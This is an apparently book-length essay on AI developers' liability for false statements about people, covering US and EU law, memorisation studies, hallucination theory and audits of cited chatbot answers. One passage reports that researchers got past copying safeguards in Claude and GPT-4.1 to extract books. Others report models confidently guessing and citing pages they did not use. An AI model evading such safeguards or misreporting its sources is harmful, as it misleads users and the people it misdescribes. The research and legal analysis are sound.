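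### Do companies want it both ways?

Critics accuse technology companies of calling content their own speech when a government regulates it and other people's when an injured person sues. The critics rely mainly on two cases about social media.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that compiling other people's speech into a feed is itself expressive, like a newspaper's choice of which opinion pieces to run. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered.

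The Court also left open whether the same applies to a feed that only responds to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a company that lets a language model decide which posts are "hateful" has made an expressive choice. Conway relied on that passage in *Garcia*. A California federal judge has since told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

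In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used *Moody* against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", which TikTok had recommended on the feed it compiled for her. The court reasoned that the feed was TikTok's own expression under *Moody*, so Section 230, which covers only other people's information, didn't protect the recommendation. It suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching for it.

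Defenders of Section 230 reply that this confuses selecting content with creating it. The editor of an anthology expresses a judgement by including a poem, but the poet still wrote it. Congress passed the statute in response to *Stratton Oakmont*, so the statute protected editorial choices from the beginning. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over Facebook's recommendation of racist material to the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

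The reply seems right about feeds. Nearly every decision to publish something is expressive in the *Moody* sense, so the *Anderson* reasoning would leave few cases for the statute to cover. A company can consistently claim the selection of posts as its own speech without claiming the posts themselves.

A chatbot's developer can say the same of the complaint about the rain, but not of the accusation of fraud. Nobody else wrote the accusation, so the developer had nothing to select. If the developer calls the accusation its own expression, it can no longer claim that someone else provided the sentence.

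A developer could instead rely only on its readers' rights, as the defendants did in *Garcia*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of what First Amendment role a company has if it doesn't claim to be the publisher. The position is consistent, since a bookseller can defend its customers' right to read books it didn't write. But a bookseller can identify who wrote its books, and a developer that disclaims authorship may be unable to do the same for its model's output.

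### Europe's product and data rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But it doesn't cover damage to reputation, so it may be of little help to Tasker. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that purely economic loss and invasions of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves.

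If the accusation made Tasker clinically depressed, he could try to claim for that, but another recital states that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer would argue that its model's answers are information too. Tasker could reply that he is complaining about how the software works, but whether or not that argument succeeded, the directive would not cover his lost customers.

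Data protection law is a better fit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires whoever decides why and how to process personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A false statement about an identifiable person can breach this duty whether or not the company counts as its author. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held an online marketplace responsible under the GDPR for personal data in a user's advertisement, and didn't let the marketplace rely on the hosting privilege.

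Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of that was false, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf, asking Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

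By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, and that a general warning about mistakes doesn't excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. The first point is hard to establish because regulators disagree about when a model's parameters contain personal data. The false answer is easier to classify as personal data because it named a real person. No decision on the complaint seems to have been published yet.

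Tasker could make a similar complaint in Europe without proving that anyone else had read the answer, which a libel claim would require. But an order to correct the system wouldn't pay for his lost work. He would have to sue for that under the GDPR's compensation rules and show that the breach had harmed him, which would probably still mean finding the homeowner.

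## How much of the output is copied and how much is invented

Whether Tasker sues for libel, a defective product or inaccurate data, someone will ask where each sentence of the output came from. Computer scientists have measured how much text the models copy, and they understand fairly well why models make up facts about people.

No study divides a chatbot's output into a copied share and an invented share. Researchers measure copying by searching for matching strings of words, and invention by checking answers against the truth. Much of what a chatbot writes is neither copied nor invented, because it restates information from the training data in new words.

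### The chance of an exact copy

To find out whether a model has memorised a passage, researchers usually take 100 tokens from a text in its training corpus, give the model the first 50, and see whether it writes the other 50 exactly. If it does, they call the passage extractable. A model may also have memorised passages that no known prompt brings out, so these tests give only a minimum for how much it has memorised.

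A single attempt can mislead, because the software draws tokens at random and may produce the passage on one run and miss it on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate how likely the exact continuation is. For a passage with tokens t₁ to t₁₀₀, that probability is

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁, …, t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁, …, t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁, …, t₉₉)

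Given the first half of a passage, a model's chance of reproducing the rest exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, as it is for any answer. If the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the chance of an exact copy is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, and a user would need fewer than two attempts on average. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.005, or roughly one in 200. At 0.5 per token, it is less than one in a quadrillion.

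Because the chance of matching a passage by luck falls quickly with its length, a long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold on books published after the models' training ended. In one of these novels, no passage reached a trillionth of the threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

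### Famous books and obscure ones

Early work on extracting training text from models was partly about privacy. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's contact details. The following year they reported that larger models memorise more, and that a passage is easier to extract if it occurs often in the training data or if the prompt quotes more of it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT.

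Cooper and colleagues studied individual books because copyright suits concern particular works. They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated at each step the probability that a model would continue the text exactly.

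Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. About 91% of the Harry Potter text lay in passages the model would complete exactly at least once in a hundred attempts, and 43% in passages it would complete exactly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, less than 0.4% of the text lay in passages the model would complete exactly at least once in a hundred attempts.

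One model had memorised a whole novel but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. An average would hide this difference. A developer could therefore truthfully tell a court that its model rarely copies, even when an author is right that it has memorised their whole novel.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four models that companies offer through their own services, with safeguards against copying. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

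These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. They also aren't typical, since most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked directly. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing from it.

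The homeowner's question is very different from a request to continue a novel. Famous books such as Harry Potter, and quotations from them, also appear all over the web, while the customer's review of the roofer, with its complaint about the rain, may appear on only one page. A model working from its parameters alone would probably not reproduce that review word for word. If an answer does contain the exact sentence, it is more likely that the system had just fetched the review page. The developer's logs might then identify the page and show that somebody else wrote the sentence, which would help the developer.

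### Copying that nobody asked for

Most users aren't trying to extract training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for travel posts, tutorials and film reviews. They compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text and counted every string of at least 50 characters that appeared in both, excluding text copied from the prompt.

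Such strings made up 7% to 15% of the text, depending on the model. The rate was higher for factual writing than for fiction, and averaged more than 27% for encyclopedia entries. A homeowner's question about a roofer is probably closer to a request for an encyclopedia entry than for a short story. Two large collections of real conversations gave similar overall rates. The true rates could be higher, because the web text ended in March 2022 and the models' training data probably included later pages and private sources.

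Aerni and colleagues found that many of the 50-character matches, which are about eight or nine English words long, were common expressions. Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

But chance can't explain all of the overlap. When the researchers asked for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events that the training data could have covered as for later ones. People also copied less than the models did. In each of the three kinds of writing the researchers compared, at least half of the human texts contained no match. Some film reviewers, however, had plagiarised so heavily that they raised the human average for reviews above 7%.

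The rain complaint is 91 characters long, so it would count as a match in this study. Part of the fraud sentence might count too, because the words "defrauded elderly customers by billing them for repairs" are 55 characters long and could easily appear in a news story about another builder. The percentage of matching text measures only borrowed wording, so the developer would still need a source for the accusation itself.

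### What a tracing tool can find

The Allen Institute for AI has built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the trillions of tokens in a model's training corpus for text that matches the model's output (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). The tool uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. This lets it find a phrase quickly despite the size of the corpus.

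According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool first splits the output into tokens. Starting at each word, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus. It then adjusts the ends so no match cuts a word in half, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

The same work gives the example of a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "when she won the 1988", and another begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". Each fragment occurs somewhere in the corpus, but that doesn't establish that the full claim appears in any single document. Dion did win the contest that year, but a false sentence that a model had assembled from true pages could produce the same kind of result. The licence sentence about Tasker would probably look like this, with one match from a page about the roofer and another from a page about the other Orrin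 Tasker.

A source can also go undetected if the model has changed its wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but much worse than another method on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match and left short fragments that many documents shared. Paraphrasing or changing names in prose should cause similar trouble. The lack of a long match therefore doesn't prove that a model invented a sentence.

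Finding text that matches an output is also different from finding out why the model wrote that output. *TRAK* (2023) describes a harder task called fact tracing, finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. To test a tracing method, researchers train a model further on a set of short texts, pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards, and check whether the method finds the texts that state them. This works because every such fact has a source. A perfect method could still identify training texts that made the words of the fraud sentence more likely, but those texts would be about other people.

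Tasker is obscure, so a cruder search may be more useful. The developer can search the corpus for "Orrin Tasker" and "Tasker Roofing", and a person can read the few pages that come up. If none mentions fraud, that is good evidence that the model invented the accusation, although the search could miss a misspelt name or a page that mentions only "the owner". The same search for a politician would return too many pages to read. In either case, the plaintiff would normally need a court order before the search, since none of the models that Aerni and colleagues tested came with a public list of its training data.

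### Facts that appear only once

The computer scientist Adam Kalai has tested whether chatbots invent facts about him. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong and all with the wrong year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three wrong dates in three attempts.

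False pages in the training data can cause errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would make things up even if every page were true. In their account, a model learns to predict text in the first stage of training, and it can learn patterns such as spelling from examples and apply them to new words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never read a particular person's birthday can't work it out from other people's.

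The formal version compares writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this roughly if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from some correction terms, the model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at sorting. When a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, nothing there helps the model sort the one right date from the 364 wrong ones.

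The next step is to estimate how often a model will face such a gap. The authors use an idea from Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. If many birthdays appear only once in a corpus, there are probably many others that it missed altogether. The share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer is called the singleton rate, s. In an idealised setting, where each question has one correct answer and that answer is random, the result is

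error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion examples, 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate would be at least about 19%, minus δ. The authors expect δ to be small after the first stage of training, because the training objective tends to reduce it.

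This doesn't make invention inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent anything, and post-training can move a model in that direction. The theorem's bound is also uninformative about whether Tasker lost his licence, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so E is 1 and the term 2/E is 2. It is more informative about details with many possible answers, such as the date he lost it or the name of a customer he cheated, which are also the details that make a false accusation believable.

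The theory leaves open what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the body of text the corpus came from, and a hallucination if it doesn't. By that definition, a model that repeats the customer's false complaint about the rain hasn't hallucinated. Section 230 similarly depends on where a statement came from, not on whether it is true.

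### Why a finished chatbot still guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining problem on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that admits it doesn't know has no chance. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

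OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Even the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong more than half the time when it gave an answer.

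Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores, which subtract wrong answers from correct ones.

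| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer that ranks its models by correct answers alone would reject the remedy. The paper proposes changing the tests to reward a model for declining to answer when it is unsure, which would also affect what developers do about false statements.

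SimpleQA's questions cover public facts and don't test accusations against private people. A model with no information about Tasker might give two different answers about him and then decline to answer, or it might produce the same stereotype about dishonest roofers twice. Still, the results make it harder for developers to describe an invented accusation as pure chance, because they can measure how readily a model guesses before releasing it.

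### A familiar name

Some researchers study how a model comes to guess by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default leads the model to decline to answer. Activations that respond to familiar names suppress this mechanism. This can happen even when the model has little information about the person, and the model then guesses. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he hadn't written.

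Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), found comparable signals in Google's Gemma models. Strengthening the signal for a known name made the model invent facts about people and things it would otherwise have declined to discuss, and strengthening the signal for an unknown name made it decline questions it could have answered. So the signals help cause the behaviour.

Work from July 2026 separates recognising a name from knowing the facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) does this by measuring how widely activations are dispersed in several sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats familiarity as a matter of degree and uses it to steer a model towards refusing.

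These findings suggest that slightly known people may be at more risk than unknown people. Tasker's name appears on a few pages about his firm and on others about a different man who lost a licence. Those pages could be enough for a model to recognise the name but not to match each fact to the right man. Nobody seems to have tested this on real people who share a name, so it is only a plausible explanation for the licence sentence.

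If a developer could reliably read such a signal, Tasker's lawyer might also argue negligence, on the grounds that a careful company would have used it to stop the answer. That argument would be premature if the signal worked only on some models or for some kinds of names.

### Whether a model contains copies

Courts have considered memorisation mainly in copyright cases, because a model that contains a copy of a work might infringe the copyright before anyone prompts it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), a dispute over song lyrics, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the lyrics memorised in the model and those in its output can be infringing copies. They noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

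A week before that ruling, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" under English law. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed because the model didn't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The courts applied different laws to different kinds of models. GEMA had also obtained its lyrics from ChatGPT with simple prompts, while Getty had dropped its claims about the generator's output during the trial. Cooper and colleagues' results also suggest that the answer will vary by model and by work.

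GEMA won again in Munich the following July, this time against Suno, whose software generates songs. The same regional court ordered Suno not to reproduce five songs and the chorus of a sixth in Germany by storing them as parameters in its models (LG München I, 2026). The songs included "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht". A separate part of the order covers the songs the software generated.

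GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style into Suno, but no melody. They made 338 attempts, 176 of them for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and took the most striking results to court. GEMA argued that such close similarity to the originals could hardly be a coincidence. Suno replied that the lyrics had largely dictated the rhythm and melody, and that its model's parameters could not store even 1% of the training data.

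Suno's point about storage is weaker than it sounds. The company had trained its models on millions of recordings, so 1% would be tens of thousands of songs. Parameters too small to hold all of those could still hold six well-known hits, much as Llama 3.1 70B memorised *1984* but well under 1% of Books3 overall. The objection about the prompts is stronger, because a user who supplies the full lyrics has supplied part of the song, but GEMA's claim was about the music, which the prompts didn't contain.

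A developer facing a libel claim could cite the Munich rulings. If the model contains the customer's complaint and reproduces it, somebody other than the developer wrote the whole statement, and it existed before the homeowner typed anything. Bambauer and Surdeanu expected courts to treat a model as having retrieved the text in this situation. A finding that the model contains the review could help the developer defeat Tasker's libel claim over it, but could also make the developer liable to the customer for copying it, at least if the review is long enough for copyright to protect.

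This is not a contradiction, because copyright liability depends on who made the copy, while Section 230 protection depends on who provided the information. Section 230 also doesn't limit intellectual property law, so an American court could hold a developer responsible for copying a text and still treat the text as somebody else's. The developer would have to be careful about what it said in each case, though, because a company that tells authors its model holds only statistical patterns will find it awkward to tell Tasker that the model stores the customer's words.

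The finding would help less in Europe, because the hosting privilege requires that content be stored at a user's request, and a copy the developer collected for its own training hardly meets that requirement.

A finding of memorisation also applies only to the text that the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues could look for *1984* in a model because the book already existed, and GEMA could compare Suno's output with existing songs. There is no earlier accusation against Tasker to compare with the sentence about fraud. Even if the model had memorised both source pages for the licence sentence word for word, neither page contains the claim.

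## Whether answers built on retrieved pages say what the pages say

Many chatbots search the web before they answer a question about a local business, and Google writes its AI Overviews from search results. These systems usually link to the pages they found, so the origin of a sentence should be easier to trace than in an answer written from the model's parameters alone. Anyone can open a cited page and check whether it contains the claim that the answer attributes to it. Researchers have done this on a large scale since 2023 and keep finding claims that the cited pages don't support.

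### From a question to a cited answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia passages. A current system might handle the homeowner's question like this:

1. The model turns "Is Tasker Roofing any good?" into search queries, such as "Tasker Roofing reviews" and "Orrin Tasker contractor licence".
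2. A search engine finds pages that match the queries.
3. A ranking program sorts the results by how relevant they seem and keeps the best few.
4. The system copies passages from those pages into the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The system attaches citations, either while the model writes or afterwards.

Searching, ranking and copying pass on words that other people wrote, much as an ordinary search engine does. The queries and the answer are new text, except where the model quotes. The citations are also new, because putting a link after a sentence implies that the linked page supports it, a claim the page's author did not make.

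Copying can also change what a passage seems to mean. For an experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia articles into 100-token passages. For each question, they retrieved 30 passages, reranked them and gave the model the best five. Each passage began with its article's title. Without such a label, a passage from a licensing board's website might name Orrin Tasker but not the state he works in.

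Models that can search the web do not always do so. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, tested three such models with 380 requests each. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched for only 50.3% of the requests and answered the rest without citations, in more than 1,300 characters on average. Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data for 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar searched for all of them because it cannot skip the search. A person who uses a chatbot with web search may therefore still get an answer that comes only from the model's parameters, with the risk that some of it is invented.

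Even after a search, an answer can include claims that don't come from the pages it cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced some claims to cited pages and some to pages that the system had found but not cited, and could not trace others to either. The untraced claims were the least accurate. Identifying the author of a claim is therefore harder, because an accusation might come from an uncited page that can be identified only from the developer's logs.

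### Which errors belong to the page's author

If a page is false and the system repeats it accurately, the page's author is mainly to blame. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google ranked him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald. If Germain had accused a rival of cheating, the rival could fairly have held him responsible. The same goes for the customer who wrote the false complaint about the rain.

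But a system doesn't have to repeat every false page it finds. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the false claims (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*), while the AI summaries above search results did worse. So developers have some control over what their systems pass on, which could matter to negligence but wouldn't make a developer the author of a customer's complaint.

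The page's author is not to blame when the system mixes up two people. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes an answer in which ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair". The article ChatGPT cited had named the right speaker. The AI Overview about the Munich publishers contained the same kind of error, as does Tasker's licence sentence. The page about the other Orrin Tasker was accurate, and its writer couldn't have prevented the mix-up.

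Responsibility is shared when the system drops a qualifier or changes a detail. Copilot presented a Czech politician's praise of NATO as fact, although it came from an interview with him. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated jokes from a Radio France segment without mentioning that it was satire. ChatGPT told a BBC evaluator that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was exonerated, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The evaluator called the error "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

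Suppose a web page reports that a customer *alleges* Tasker overcharged her, and the chatbot writes that he overcharged her. The page's author should be responsible for publishing the allegation, but not for the certainty the chatbot added. A court could treat the missing "alleges" much like the missing "not" in *Roommates.com*, though dropping "alleges" changes the meaning less.

Some claims have no source at all. When a BBC evaluator asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed quotations to the union and the city council that appear in none of the cited articles. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, makes a similar complaint about an AI Overview. The people who wrote the cited pages aren't responsible for such claims and may be harmed by them too. In the EBU study, 54% of Gemini's answers attributed information to a news organisation in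 a way that was wrong or impossible to verify. The evaluators had asked the assistants to use particular broadcasters' material where possible, which may have encouraged these attributions.

A model can also misread the absence of information. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that the broadcaster had said he did not give the salute. In an example from the Miami Herald, an AI Overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Yo-Yo Ma, but still answered that there was no record of his induction. A chatbot searching a public register could similarly report that a licensed roofer has no licence.

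### What the audits found

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check whether citations supported the answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These systems are now out of date, but later audits have mostly used versions of the same two measures.

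The Tow Center for Digital Journalism instead tested whether search tools can identify a text's origin. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, it gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. An ordinary Google search found every article within the first three results. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

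The Tow Center found that 154 citations in Grok 3's 200 answers led to error pages. This matters to a person who wants to sue the original author, because a plaintiff can't pursue the author of a page that doesn't exist. The center's figures don't measure false statements, although they are often quoted as if they did.

The EBU study covered news answers in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters collected answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then evaluated 2,709 of them. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45%, a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

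Sourcing problems included missing links as well as links to the wrong page, so the 31% isn't a rate of unsupported claims. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. In the BBC's part of the tests, the proportion of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

Three audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, which builds claim-checking software, ran one at the request of The New York Times, and Webb (2026) describes it in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. The other two are academic studies, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026).

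| Audit | What people asked | What the checker compared | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1,609 short factual questions | 4,876 claims with the passages Google linked to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | trending searches that produced 7,491 Overviews | 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, many of them long | 12,175 cited statements with the cited pages | about 57%, after correcting for the checker's errors |

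The results are too far apart to give a single error rate for AI Overviews. Even on health, where two of the audits overlap, Xu and colleagues found support for about 95% of claims and Agnoli and colleagues for about 57%. The first figure comes from only 74 Overviews, which answered whatever people were searching for that spring. The second comes from questions averaging 44 words, taken from a test for medical chatbots. The two teams also used different software to judge support. A party that cites either figure in court should expect the other side to cite the other.

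Of the 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported, most were missing from the cited pages. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims and conflicted with each other about another 1.4%. Some of the missing claims may have been on social media pages that the researchers didn't collect. If every unsupported claim in an Overview that cited such a page was on that page, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is generous, so some claims almost certainly were unsupported.

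More accurate answers aren't necessarily better supported by their sources. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across two versions of Google's model, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test contained errors and that its questions weren't what people really search for. That is a reasonable criticism of the overall figures, but it doesn't explain the change, since both versions answered the same questions. The small sample is a better reason for caution.

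Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how well it met doctors' standards of accuracy. Overviews without citations did about as well as the others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited less often (84.7%) and was right more often (93.7%). Both accuracy and sourcing matter in a libel case. Tasker has no claim if the accusation is true, but if it is false, he still needs to know whether somebody else provided it.

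None of these audits included questions about people as obscure as Tasker. Sport is the most common topic of trending searches, for instance, and a football result appears on thousands of pages.

### A page the model may not have used

A citation can be correct even if the model never relied on the page. Most audits test only whether the cited page supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the page was also among those the system fetched and had a causal effect on the statement.

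A model asked for the capital of Germany, for example, can answer "Berlin" from its parameters and then cite any fetched page that agrees. The citation looks the same as one to a page the model had used. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards.

To test for this, the researchers used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They collected its answers to questions people had typed into Google, then took cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, and pasted them without context into other documents. When they asked the questions again, the model produced the same phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

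The 57% is the highest result from a test with planted text on a single model from 2024, so it can't be used as a rate for ordinary answers, though it is sometimes taken to mean that more than half of all citations are unfaithful. The test also assumes that a model that cites the planted phrase must have matched words without using the document, which is likely but unproven. Still, the result is good reason to doubt that a link identifies where a sentence came from. Agnoli and colleagues consider the same explanation for their own results, and also consider that the model may have relied mostly on its parameters, but they couldn't tell which was right.

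Suppose the model wrote the sentence about fraud from its parameters, and the system then found an old forum post that made the same accusation. The post's author is responsible for the post. It is harder to say that the author *provided* the chatbot's sentence, since the model would have written it anyway. Under the test that Bambauer and Surdeanu expected courts to apply, the developer could still rely on the post, even though the system only happened to find it afterward.

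If a court did care about the mechanism, the developer could delete the post from the model's input and rerun the prompt many times, since the answers vary. If the accusation disappeared, the post was probably the source, but if it kept coming back, the model can produce it without the post. Tasker can't run this test because he doesn't control what goes into the model's input.

Sometimes the late citation is to a page that doesn't support the sentence. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, called such links "ceremonial citations" in the EBU study. A page that only mentions Tasker's name might appear to be the source of the fraud accusation, though its author would have no responsibility for the accusation.

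### Checking a sentence before anyone reads it

The software behind these audits could also run before an answer appears. It would compare each sentence with the fetched pages and make the system delete or rewrite anything the pages don't support. Tasker's lawyer might propose this kind of check as a safer design.

Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each Overview into single factual claims and then compare each claim with the cited pages. The model sorted the claims into five groups, depending on whether the pages supported the claim clearly, supported it only in broader terms, conflicted with each other, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The researchers estimate that this sorting is 95.6% accurate. In a hand-checked sample of 100 verdicts, the model never wrongly labelled a supported claim as contradicted or missing. It was less reliable at extracting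 claims, overlooking about one fact in six, and those facts were never checked against the pages.

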